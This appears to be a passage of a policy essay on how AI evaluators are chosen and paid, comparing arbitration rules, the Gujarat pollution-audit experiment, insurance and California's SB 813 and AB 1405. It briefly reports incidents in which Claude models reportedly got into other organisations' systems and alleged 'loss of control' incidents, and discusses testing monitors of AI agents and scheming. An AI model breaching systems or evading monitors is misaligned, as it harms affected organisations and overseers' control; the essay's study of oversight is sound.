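The best argument for fees is that good evaluation is expensive. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for a large field of assessors. Even an impartial evaluator will miss problems if it has too few researchers, and a developer can then truthfully announce that outsiders found nothing. Fees also make the companies that create the risk pay for the testing. When a nonprofit tests their products unpaid, its donors in effect subsidise some of the richest companies in the world.

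Apollo Research (2026) said it left its charitable sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, in order to grow. It expected demand for its work to keep rising and thought it would be hard to meet that demand as a nonprofit. It raised money from investors, partly to build tools that monitor AI agents, and planned to offer these tools first to companies at the forefront of developing or using such agents.

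Selling monitoring tools makes Apollo less dependent on evaluation fees, but it could also create the conflict of interest that led Congress to ban auditors from selling many non-audit services to the companies they audit. If Apollo sold monitoring tools to a developer and then assessed whether that developer's monitoring worked, it would be examining its own product. Apollo's ban on side grants and investments doesn't cover such sales.

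Apollo added a safeguard by giving one of its three board seats to a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, has criticised developers' power over evaluators, so he is unlikely to overlook the problem, but the other two directors can outvote him.

METR, by contrast, describes independent funding as crucial to pursuing the research it finds most promising, and says it helps keep that research accurate. An evaluator that doesn't take fees can turn a developer away and still pay its staff. It can also study models without an invitation from their developers, as METR has done. METR's recent fundraising suggests that an evaluator can grow without fees, at least if it is already well known.

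Donors also have preferences about what an evaluator finds. Those who give because they fear AI might lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding nothing to worry about. Financial researchers have found a similar problem when investors, rather than issuers, pay for credit ratings. *CLS Blue Sky Blog's Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which participants' ratings shifted with the position of the investor who was their client. The bias was smaller when the company had more sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the rating. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, but it is a reason to consider which findings any payer would prefer.

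METR has more than a dozen named supporters, so it could probably disappoint any one of them without seriously harming its funding, much as an auditor with many clients could. But donors who share a worldview could all leave for the same reason, in which case having many of them would give little protection.

On balance, refusing fees is worthwhile for an evaluator that can afford it. In both the bond and factory studies, payment by the examined party was associated with more favorable results, and an evaluator that takes no fees has less to lose. The benefit is limited, however, because METR made its concessions without receiving any fee. A paid evaluator with many clients, published standards and no hope of being acquired might well be more independent than an unpaid one that needs a single developer's permission to do its work.

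## Where appointment rules fail for paid, continuing audits

An AI developer and an evaluator could fairly easily adopt arbitration's rules on appointment, which would have them discuss only practical matters before signing, take notes and disclose past ties. But these rules depend on several features of a legal dispute that an AI audit lacks, most importantly an opposing party.

### An opponent who can object

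The UK Supreme Court's *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020) shows how much an opponent contributes. Halliburton had done cementing work on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and, after an explosion there, claimed on its insurance policy with Chubb. They could not agree on a chair for the arbitration, so a court appointed Kenneth Rokison, whom Chubb had proposed. Chubb later appointed him in a second case about the same disaster, and nobody told Halliburton.

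Halliburton found out about the second appointment and asked a court to remove Rokison. It lost there and on appeal, then went to the Supreme Court. The judges decided that Rokison had breached a legal duty to disclose the appointment, but they left him in place, partly because the duty had been unclear at the time. So even a determined opponent can fail to remove an arbitrator. But the case made the duty clear to English arbitrators, and that happened because Halliburton had a reason to pursue it through three courts.

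Halliburton complained that Chubb could present arguments to Rokison in the second case that Halliburton would never hear. People who rely on an AI evaluation are always in this position. They may use the model or live with its risks, but they take no part in the developer's talks with the evaluator and cannot challenge the evaluator. Von Arx and the researchers OpenAI dismissed have partly filled the role of an opposing party by publicly criticising the November agreements, but they have no right to see the full contracts, and nobody has to rule on their objections.

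Copying the rules word for word would not work either. UNCITRAL defines a private conversation as one held without the presence or knowledge of "the other disputing party". An audit has no other disputing party, so the rule would forbid nothing.

Developers could create a weak substitute by inviting several evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to do this and to let evaluators publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's employees. A second evaluator could expose a lenient first one, but both would depend on the same developer, whereas Halliburton did not need Chubb's goodwill.

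A government could also take the opponent's place. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers who report to federal overseers. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would typically still select and pay these verifiers under the current proposals. An overseer that receives only the finished report could question its conclusions but would know little about the conversations that led to the verifier's appointment.

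### Undoing a biased result

An opponent can also ask a court to set aside a biased award. In England, a party that asks a court to remove an arbitrator over justifiable doubts about the arbitrator's impartiality does not have to prove substantial injustice.

An AI evaluation usually has no legal force, so a court has nothing to annul. By the time someone shows that the evaluator was biased, the developer may have released the model. If it also published the model's weights, it cannot recall them.

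Arbitration's remedy is also limited because, as the UK Supreme Court pointed out, parties cannot appeal against an arbitrator's findings of fact, and outsiders may not know that a case exists. By contrast, anyone can criticise a published evaluation, as Albert and Holznagel did with the platform audits. Such criticism can damage a weak report's reputation, provided the evaluator published enough evidence for critics to examine.

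Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, such as after a major change to the model. A certifying body could count the evaluator's independence among these assumptions. If it learned of an undisclosed tie, it would suspend the certificate until someone else had checked the work. Suspension would be a reasonable equivalent to setting aside an arbitration award, but it would matter only to a developer that needed the certificate.

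### Substance and evidence

An arbitrator doesn't need to know much about a dispute before the hearing, because both sides will explain it to her there. But if an evaluator waits until the audit to learn about the system it is evaluating, the contract may already exclude the records it needs.

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a developer's monitoring system detects misbehavior by AI agents. Before signing a contract, the evaluator has to ask which actions the system records, how long the developer keeps the records and which failures the developer already knows about. The answer to the last question comes very close to the merits, and UNCITRAL's code would forbid giving it. But without asking, the evaluator might spend its eight weeks testing the cases the system handles best.

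Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust their scope when new issues emerge. This would leave less to settle in advance, but the two sides would keep negotiating during the work. Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote in a post reproduced by thezvi that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements to access and scope. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" because he thought Altman's public promise had already settled the matter. A rule that covers only contact before the contract would not affect such negotiations once the work has begun.

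The two fields also differ in where the evidence comes from. In the dispute over the hospital wing, each side will produce documents that the other would rather leave out, whereas an AI evaluator gets most of its evidence from the developer. ITPro reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An outside evaluator could not test this allegation without the company's incident records, and the first phase of METR's work covers only one training run.

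If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable (an "adverse inference"). Financial auditors have standards for a similar situation. But the remedy works only if the auditor knows what to ask for, and an auditor that hopes for another contract may hesitate to use it.

Arbitrators can also think in private. UNCITRAL forbids them to reveal their deliberations, so the party that appointed one of them should not learn which way the tribunal is leaning. By contrast, AI companies and evaluators discussed having company employees observe embedded teams at work, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The concern is legitimate, but an observer could also warn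 the company about an unwelcome finding long before the evaluator had written a draft.

### Renewal as the next approach

An arbitrator's job ends with the award, and the same party can appoint her again only if it has another dispute. In a yearly audit, the developer and the evaluator often arrange the next engagement while finishing the current one, for example by discussing next year's dates when the developer comments on a draft. The pre-engagement stage of the next contract then overlaps with the evaluator's work under the current one.

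OpenAI's agreements with METR already overlap. When the two announced a first assessment, they still had to agree on the scope of a second, so METR may have to negotiate with OpenAI while examining its training run. The overlap at Anthropic is larger. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was beginning to give METR employee-like access. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. It was also investigating incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

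METR may have received better access simply because it did good work. But it is hard to say when Anthropic appointed METR, and a rule about the period before an appointment can't be applied without that date. Anthropic also thinks evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, but an evaluator that has spent a year learning one developer's systems will find it hard to avoid some operational dependence.

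The evaluator's rights can also change with the relationship. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learn how its models operate. New firms probably make more mistakes, but replacing a critical evaluator with a new one would give Anthropic a right of approval that it did not have over the old one. Arbitration's rules would not prevent this, because the conversation before each contract could comply with them.

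Those rules barely cover overlapping appointments. Under the IBA guidelines, an arbitrator may have to disclose that the same party has appointed her again while the first case is still running. UNCITRAL specifically requires arbitrators to disclose prospective concurrent work as a lawyer or expert witness, but has no specific requirement for prospective work as an arbitrator. Overlap is unusual enough in arbitration that a general duty of disclosure can deal with it, but it happens every year in a renewed audit.

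More thorough audits would make the problem worse. Brundage and colleagues recommend yearly or half-yearly reviews of a company's governance, further reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. An evaluator working this way would probably notice more but would hardly ever be between engagements, so a rule that applied only between engagements would cover almost nothing.

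### Whether the difference is only one of degree

The best reply to this argument is that arbitrators want repeat business too. The UK Supreme Court acknowledged that many arbitrators depend on appointments for much of their livelihood, and that this may discourage them from managing a case firmly against the wishes of the parties' lawyers. It also quoted the arbitration specialist Martin Hunter, who admitted that when representing a client he looked for an arbitrator with "the maximum predisposition towards my client, but with the minimum appearance of bias."

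Fields with few arbitrators, such as shipping and commodities, closely resemble AI evaluation. One incident can lead to several appointments for the same person, and GAFTA, the grain trade's association, does not require its arbitrators to disclose them. If experienced traders accept this arrangement, it is fair to ask why an AI evaluator should meet a higher standard.

Puig and Strezhnev's *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017) found that appointment alone may be enough to sway an arbitrator. Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* gives the size of the effect in one experiment with 266 participants. Those who thought a party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay costs than they would have been under a blind appointment. Arbitrators have a lot of discretion over costs, and nobody had offered the participants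 another case.

*Reconceptualizing the party-appointed arbitrator and the meaning of impartiality* (2023) argues that most empirical claims about biased party appointees have serious flaws. If so, arbitrators may resist the temptation of repeat business quite well. But they work in front of the opposing party and usually two fellow arbitrators, so their record would be weak evidence about evaluators who have neither.

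The reply succeeds with respect to motives. An evaluator hoping for a renewal faces much the same temptation as an arbitrator hoping for another case, so anyone who trusts arbitrators should not dismiss evaluators because of it.

An AI evaluator has a stronger incentive to favour its client than an arbitrator has to favour one side. Suppose an arbitrator's ruling for a builder makes builders 10 percentage points more likely to appoint her again and hospitals 10 points less likely. If both pay the same, she gains nothing by favouring the builder. An AI evaluator, by contrast, has few clients who would reward it for being strict. Reuters reported that AI companies and evaluators discussed barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would make the evaluator even more dependent on its current client.

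An AI auditor's motive differs from an arbitrator's only in degree, but the lack of anyone who can enforce the appointment rules is a difference in kind. The UK Supreme Court explained that disclosure lets the parties to an arbitration take advice and then object or find another solution. Grain traders can accept repeat appointments because both sides know the custom and use the same arbitrators. The public has not agreed to any such custom in AI evaluation and has no procedure for objecting.

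### Rules that carry over

Four of arbitration's rules would still help AI evaluators if someone or something else did the opponent's job.

A limit on topics must allow technical questions, because the evaluator needs them to set its scope, but it can still forbid predictions about the result. Because no opposing party is present, the evaluator needs some other protection against pressure to change its standards. Brundage and colleagues recommend *pre-registration*, a scientific practice in which researchers write down their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they know the results. If an evaluator deposited its pre-registration with an outside body before the negotiations, the developer could still argue for a different criterion, but the change would be visible.

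The limit would also have to last for the whole relationship and cover remarks about renewal. Under UNCITRAL's code, an arbitrator's fee proposals reach the parties through the institution that runs the case or, if there is none, through the sole or presiding arbitrator. An evaluator could similarly keep the people who write the report out of talks about fees and renewals. This would work better in larger organisations, because in one with twenty people the report's writers would probably hear about the talks anyway.

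A record of contacts between auditor and developer is useful only if someone reads it. An arbitrator's notes are useful because the opposing party may later demand an explanation, but in an audit nobody is likely to ask for one. Brundage and colleagues want companies to comment on an audit only at defined points, and auditors to document the comments so that readers can see how objections were handled. The auditor could also publish the dates, participants and subjects of all its meetings with the developer, and give the full notes to an accreditation body. If both sides kept notes, the accreditation body could compare them. People could still talk off the record, so the rule would also need a penalty for omitting conversations, such as loss of accreditation.

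Disclosure should begin when a developer first approaches an evaluator. UNCITRAL's disclosure duty applies to anyone a party has contacted about a possible appointment, even if the party later chooses someone else. In AI auditing, the duty has to apply to the developer as well, because only the developer knows every evaluator it approached.

Transluce set a good example on timing by publishing what it planned to assess, and under what conditions, before it had any results. Readers could then criticise the arrangement while OpenAI and Transluce could still change it. But publication alone leaves the choice of evaluator with the developer. For disclosure to have the effect it has in arbitration, someone else, such as a regulator or an accreditor, would need the power to reject the evaluator within a fixed period.

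The fourth rule requires evaluators to disclose earlier engagements. For AI, it has to cover other work with the developer as well as evaluations. Apollo Research states that its pilot builds on joint work with OpenAI, in which Apollo stress-tested training methods meant to prevent scheming. That work gave Apollo relevant experience, but might also make it reluctant to conclude that methods it had helped to improve were failing. Apollo disclosed the connection itself, and a rule would ensure that others did the same.

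A rule that covered only earlier evaluations would miss Accenture's commercial partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide, but the partnership could be worth much more to Accenture.

Lady Arden, a judge in the Halliburton case, thought that an arbitrator could generally disclose a further appointment without breaching confidentiality by naming only the party common to both cases. An evaluator with a confidential contract could likewise publish the developer's name, the dates and the type of work. If it had a more serious tie that it could not disclose, it should turn down the job, as an arbitrator would have to.

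In arbitration, the opposing party looks for ties that a candidate did not disclose. AI evaluators would instead need a public register of these ties, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and someone with the time and authority to check it for missing entries.

### A third renewal

Suppose an evaluator has tested a developer's monitoring system three years in a row and is about to discuss a third renewal with the developer. Each year, the evaluator has AI agents attempt 200 harmful actions and counts how many the system misses. Last year the system missed 40, or 20%.

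The developer and the evaluator follow a contact rule modelled on arbitration. Before they sign, they may discuss staff, dates, conflicts of interest, access and fees, but not the likely findings. They keep notes of these talks, and the evaluator discloses its earlier engagements.

At the meeting that closes a year's engagement, the developer's head of safety might tell the evaluator that its report was unfair and caused trouble with the board. Appointment rules don't cover this remark, because it concerns finished work. Forbidding such remarks would be unwise, since the developer may have found a real mistake. But the evaluator now knows that its contract may not be renewed, even if nobody mentions the report again.

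The table lists several things that could happen next.

| Event | Under the contact rule | Control that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks whether the evaluator expects a better result this year | Forbidden | The contact rule, if someone reads the notes |
| The developer suggests counting only harmful actions that the agents complete | Unclear, since this is a question of method | Results under both the old and new definitions |
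| The developer offers four weeks instead of eight and withholds the system's logs | Allowed, since time and access are practical matters | A published comparison with last year's terms |
| The evaluator softens its report without anyone asking | Not covered, since there is no contact | Outside inspection of its files |
| The developer hires another evaluator | Allowed | Public reasons for the change and a reply from the old evaluator |

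The suggestion to count only completed actions shows how much a small change in definition can matter. Suppose the monitoring system misses 38 of the 200 actions this year, but the agents complete only 12 of those 38. The evaluator can then truthfully report a miss rate of 6% under the new definition. A reader who remembers last year's 20% will think the system has improved greatly, although the rate under the old definition is still 19%. The new definition may be sensible, because an action that fails does less harm, so the evaluator should be free to adopt it as long as it publishes both figures in the first year.

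Inspection would catch more problems than any of the other controls. An inspector with access to the evaluator's files could compare this year's tests, drafts and contract terms with last year's. If the first draft called the monitoring system "unreliable" and the final report said it had "room for improvement", the inspector could ask what new evidence justified the change.

Inspecting drafts would still miss an evaluator that softened its judgement before writing anything down, so the inspector should sometimes rescore the original data. Unless the law required access, the developer would also have to agree in the contract to let the inspector see its confidential material. Neither rescoring nor better access would recover evidence that the evaluator never received. If logs were missing, for example, the inspector could only report that they were missing.

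If the developer hires another evaluator, the old one loses access to new files. The new evaluator could follow the contact rule perfectly and still know why the old one was replaced. Readers would learn the reason only if the developer had to explain the change and the old evaluator could respond publicly, as happens when an American company dismisses its financial auditor.

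## Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plants choose and pay their auditors, much as AI developers choose and often pay their evaluators. In 2009 and 2010, a group of economists and the state's pollution regulator introduced independent selection and payment of auditors for about half of the plants in two industrial regions. Their experiment is the best direct test of what these changes can achieve.

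### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor visits each plant in three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The court that created the system included safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

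*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit system was largely corrupt anyway. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the two regions that needed this type of audit. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new arrangement with four parts:

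- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had funded.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

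The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their auditors, and 29% of their audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention than suspiciously low ones. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders.

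In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. This matters for AI because people often defend an evaluator by pointing to its integrity, and Gujarat's auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed.

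The experiment does not show how much of this was due to payment, because every plant in the treatment group received all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. With back-checks alone, an auditor that wanted to be rehired would still profit from a reputation for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor might also skip the measurements if the fee did not cover the cost.

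To separate the effects of the four parts completely, the researchers would have needed a group for each of the 16 possible combinations, with only about 30 plants in each. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. But independent payment alone might have achieved little, so the Gujarat experiment does not prove that developers should not pay their evaluators.

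### What would have to hold for AI

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because back-checkers could repeat the auditors' measurements. Both used the same technology and procedures at the same outlets, and the law set the pollution limit. Some AI tests can be repeated in the same way, such as counting how many hacking tasks a model completes. A saved copy of a model is even easier to recheck than a chimney's emissions, because it doesn't change between tests.

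But two competent evaluators may read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model was scheming. If an evaluator's pay depended on matching a second evaluator, it would have a reason to report whatever it expected the other to say. An evaluator that noticed a new danger first would look inaccurate and lose money. Paying for accuracy therefore makes sense only for tests with settled scoring rules. For everything else, it would be better to publish the evaluators' disagreements.

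Back-checks would also deter AI evaluators less because they do so few audits. With 20% of readings back-checked, an auditor in Gujarat that filed ten false readings had about an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an AI evaluator with three engagements a year would face only a 49% chance. Restoring the original deterrent would require repeating about half of all evaluations, which would be expensive.

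Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, with more capacity than the experiment needed. The colleges that did the back-checks were certified for a different class of plant, so they would never compete with the auditors they were checking. In AI, the only organisation able to repeat a specialised test may be a direct rival or close partner of the one that did it first.

Finally, the plants were required to take part. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure, yet about 30% of the plants in the sample submitted none in a given year, some claiming they were exempt. An AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could usually refuse. The cleaner air and water also depended on a regulator that used its powers. An accurate report on a dangerous model might change very little if nobody could act on it.

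### Five ways to change the arrangement

Most proposals for AI change who selects the evaluator, who pays, or both. The table shows their usual form.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sees the report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Depends on the fund's rules | Developers may stop contributing |
| Public assignment | A public body | Developers, through a levy | The public body, and the public if the law requires it | Few suitable evaluators |
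| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer | The developer | The developer and the state | Developers can pick a lenient verifier |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer, and the public if the law requires it | The insurer bears only part of the loss |
| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers | The government, and the public in part | Political pressure and limited access |

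### A pooled fund

In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than twenty entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into TÜV, a large system of independent safety inspection. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to follow this example by setting up a common fund that would select and pay the assessors.

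Each company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund run by an independent nonprofit. When the fund was proposed in 2025, this came to between $10 million and $50 million per company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first money. The fund would decide which assessors qualify and which methods they may use, and would rotate assessors after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

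Suppose five developers each pay $20 million into the fund, which divides the $100 million equally among ten evaluators. One evaluator publishes a harsh report, and the developer it criticised leaves the fund. If the fund spreads the loss equally, that evaluator loses $2 million of its $10 million. It would have lost the full $10 million if the developer had been paying it that amount under a direct contract.

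But the other nine evaluators, who had nothing to do with the report, lose $18 million between them. They and the fund's managers might then press the evaluator that wrote it to be more careful next time. A fund reduces the pressure from a single client but gives everyone it pays a shared interest in keeping the contributors happy. Fixing contributions several years ahead would help, and a legal duty to contribute would help more.

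Industry would also have a say in who qualifies and which methods are accepted. Koivula and Tlaie would balance this with input from academics and nonprofits, but the companies know the most about their own systems and can afford to send people to every meeting. A voluntary fund also could not make a company admit the assessor the fund had selected. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out of the fund and pay nothing.

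### Assignment by a public body

A regulator could assign evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It would keep a list of accredited evaluators for each kind of test, exclude those with conflicts of interest, and pick one of the rest at random. The evaluator would receive a fixed fee from a levy on all developers and deliver its report to the regulator. Brundage and colleagues list regulator-run funds among the alternatives worth studying, and think even a small levy could pay for many more audits.

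Random assignment would remove almost all of the bias that comes from developers choosing their auditors, provided the list of auditors was fair. Screened selection in arbitration, by contrast, still lets a party choose but hides that choice from the arbitrator.

Developers would object that a randomly assigned evaluator might be incompetent or careless with their secrets. One compromise is to let the developer reject one candidate without giving a reason, but this restores part of the bias. In the simple model of selection, a developer that freely chose among four candidates, with σ = 10 and ρ = 0.6, moved the expected risk score by about 6 points. If the developer can only reject the candidate it expects to be strictest, and the regulator then picks one of the other three at random, the score still moves by about 2 points. The effect of a veto falls to 1 point with ten candidates, but with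 only two, a veto is the same as a free choice.

Since there are so few evaluators for each kind of AI test, a regulator should probably accept a developer's objection to an evaluator only if the developer states a reason, such as a tie to a competitor or a past leak. The regulator could also publish how often each developer objects.

The regulator would decide which evaluators get on the list and set their fee, and either decision could favour developers. If the fee were too low, evaluators could make money only by skimping, as auditors did in Gujarat's old market. Politicians might also press the regulator to protect a national champion. Choosing evaluators from the list at random would at least make it difficult to give a particular developer a friendly one.

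### Licensed private verifiers

Many reformers think a regulator would not understand frontier AI well enough to do this job. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which the state sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to oversee developers, who must pay for the oversight. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a version called "private governance", and Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, turned it into model legislation. Supporters argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition would make them keep their standards up to date.

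Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a multi-year pilot in which the state may approve up to five such organisations. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers, which gives the verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. This is a serious flaw, and competition could make it worse. Competition improves quality when customers want quality, but a developer may mainly want a certificate. In the simple model, a developer that consulted all five of Connecticut's verifiers before choosing one could move its expected score by about 7 points.

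The more a certificate helps a developer in a lawsuit, the more the developer gains from finding a verifier who will grant it. In Connecticut, certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

Supporters can reply that the state could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, and that losing all its clients at once should outweigh the profit from pleasing one of them. I find this convincing only if the state regularly checks the verifiers' work. Gujarat could also withdraw its auditors' certificates, and most of them seem to have taken the risk. A licensing state could fix much of the problem by assigning the verifiers itself, as in the public assignment model, while private verifiers still did the technical work.

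### Insurers who bear the loss

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to hire strict evaluators and ignore a developer's complaints about them. The developer would still pay for the evaluation through its premium, but the insurer would be the evaluator's client. Brundage and colleagues also regard insurers as natural clients for auditors. Brundage's many co-authors include staff of a company that works on AI insurance, though they state that not every author endorses every claim.

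An insurer's incentive to seek an accurate audit is limited by the loss it would bear. Suppose an audit uncovers a fault that adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident. If the developer fixed the fault, an insurer that covers the whole loss would save an expected $40 million a year, but one whose policy pays at most $500 million would save only $10 million. Once the damage is large enough to bankrupt the insurer, further damage would not affect its incentives.

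Koivula and Tlaie think insurers could reward good assessments with lower premiums, but point out that AI could cause harm in many places around the world at once. Car insurers can set prices using data from thousands of separate accidents, while AI insurers have few past losses to learn from, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from all its users on the same day. Koivula and Tlaie also want strong liability laws, because an insurer has no reason to worry about harm for which nobody can sue.

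Insurance also leaves a selection problem, because the developer would presumably choose its insurer and favour the one with the lowest premium, which is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk. Losses soon correct such mistakes in ordinary insurance, but an insurer covering a rare disaster could be wrong for twenty years and still appear highly successful.

Supporters could answer that the law can set a high minimum for cover, that insurers can share large risks among themselves, and that the state can cover losses beyond a certain size. These measures would help with the cap. But an insurer may raise the premium instead of demanding a safer model. It also has no commercial reason to publish what its evaluators found, so the law would have to require publication separately.

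### Government evaluators

A state institute has no paying clients to lose, and it can offer more capacity than most private evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20, while Britain's AI Security Institute reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The American equivalent had far fewer resources.

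However, a government that wants its country's AI companies to beat foreign ones might be glad if its institute found nothing alarming. It might also want to buy the model being evaluated for its army. An institute's budget can shrink after an election, and it may struggle to match the salaries that developers pay. Brundage and colleagues do not want to rely entirely on governments because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, capacity and agility.

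Another weak point is that public reports on government evaluations are still uncommon outside Britain, whose institute publishes a relatively large amount about its methods and findings. Some secrecy is justified, but readers cannot easily distinguish it from secrecy that protects a minister from embarrassment.

Cooperation between countries could reduce the political risk, because one government cannot quietly tone down the result of a test that several governments ran. In July 2025, eight countries and the European Commission took part in a joint exercise to evaluate AI agents.

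Governments may be most useful for rechecking private evaluations, as the engineering colleges did for audits in Gujarat. A state institute could repeat a random sample of evaluations and publish how often its results differed from the originals. This would require much less capacity than evaluating every model, and the institute would not compete with the evaluators it checked. It would still need a legal right to access the models and records those evaluators had used.

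### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither changes who selects or pays them.

The first, SB 813, creates a state label for "independent verification organizations" (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). California's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for the label by the start of 2028, along with the procedures for withdrawing it, including when conflicts of interest impair an organisation's independence. The law doesn't require any developer to hire such an organisation.

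An organisation with the label may take payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the results. The agency must also consider whether the organisation is free of "operational or management dependence" on that company. An embedded evaluator that relies on a developer's tools might have trouble meeting this condition if the agency interprets it strictly. Each organisation must report yearly on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence.

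SB 813 therefore regulates one aspect of payment and some disclosure. It leaves selection to the developer and contains no specific rule on early contact. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says that the organisations will "remain independent from the entities they assess". But the law sets no limit on the share of an organisation's income that may come from one client, so an organisation could still depend financially on a developer it assesses.

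Earlier drafts of the law gave developers a much stronger reason to want a certificate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a draft that gave them civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. Another draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. This change probably does more for independence than some of the independence criteria, because developers gain less from finding a lenient auditor.

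The second law, AB 1405, is stricter about auditors' ties. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Much of METR's and Apollo's current work, such as testing what a model can do, may fall outside that definition.

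According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not:

- conduct an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence (a reasonable audit fee alone doesn't count);
- evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company;
- assign someone who worked for the company on the matter under audit within the past 12 months.

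People working on an audit also may not seek or negotiate a job with the company until their part in it is over.

These rules would cover several conflicts that have already come up. If Apollo sold a monitoring tool to a developer, it probably could not conduct a covered audit of that tool. A partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic might count as a business tie, though a court or the agency would have to decide. An auditor could still take a job with the developer the day after the audit. An earlier draft banned this for 12 months, but the legislature removed the ban.

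Under AB 1405, the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law restricts early contact between them only where it creates a forbidden tie. The auditor must give its report to the company but need not publish it. The report must list gaps in the evidence and in the auditor's access, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. An inspector could use these records to rescore an old audit, but the law doesn't create regular inspections, and the agency may investigate only after it receives a report of a violation. Accountants and their firms can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

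The industry group TechCA opposed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. A hearing summary on Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards, so a register could give weak auditors false credibility. This worry is reasonable. The final law requires auditors to follow industry standards only where suitable ones exist, and the state must declare that registration is not an endorsement. But without a register, the public would know even less about who audits AI companies and would have no official place to report misconduct.

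### Voluntary rules

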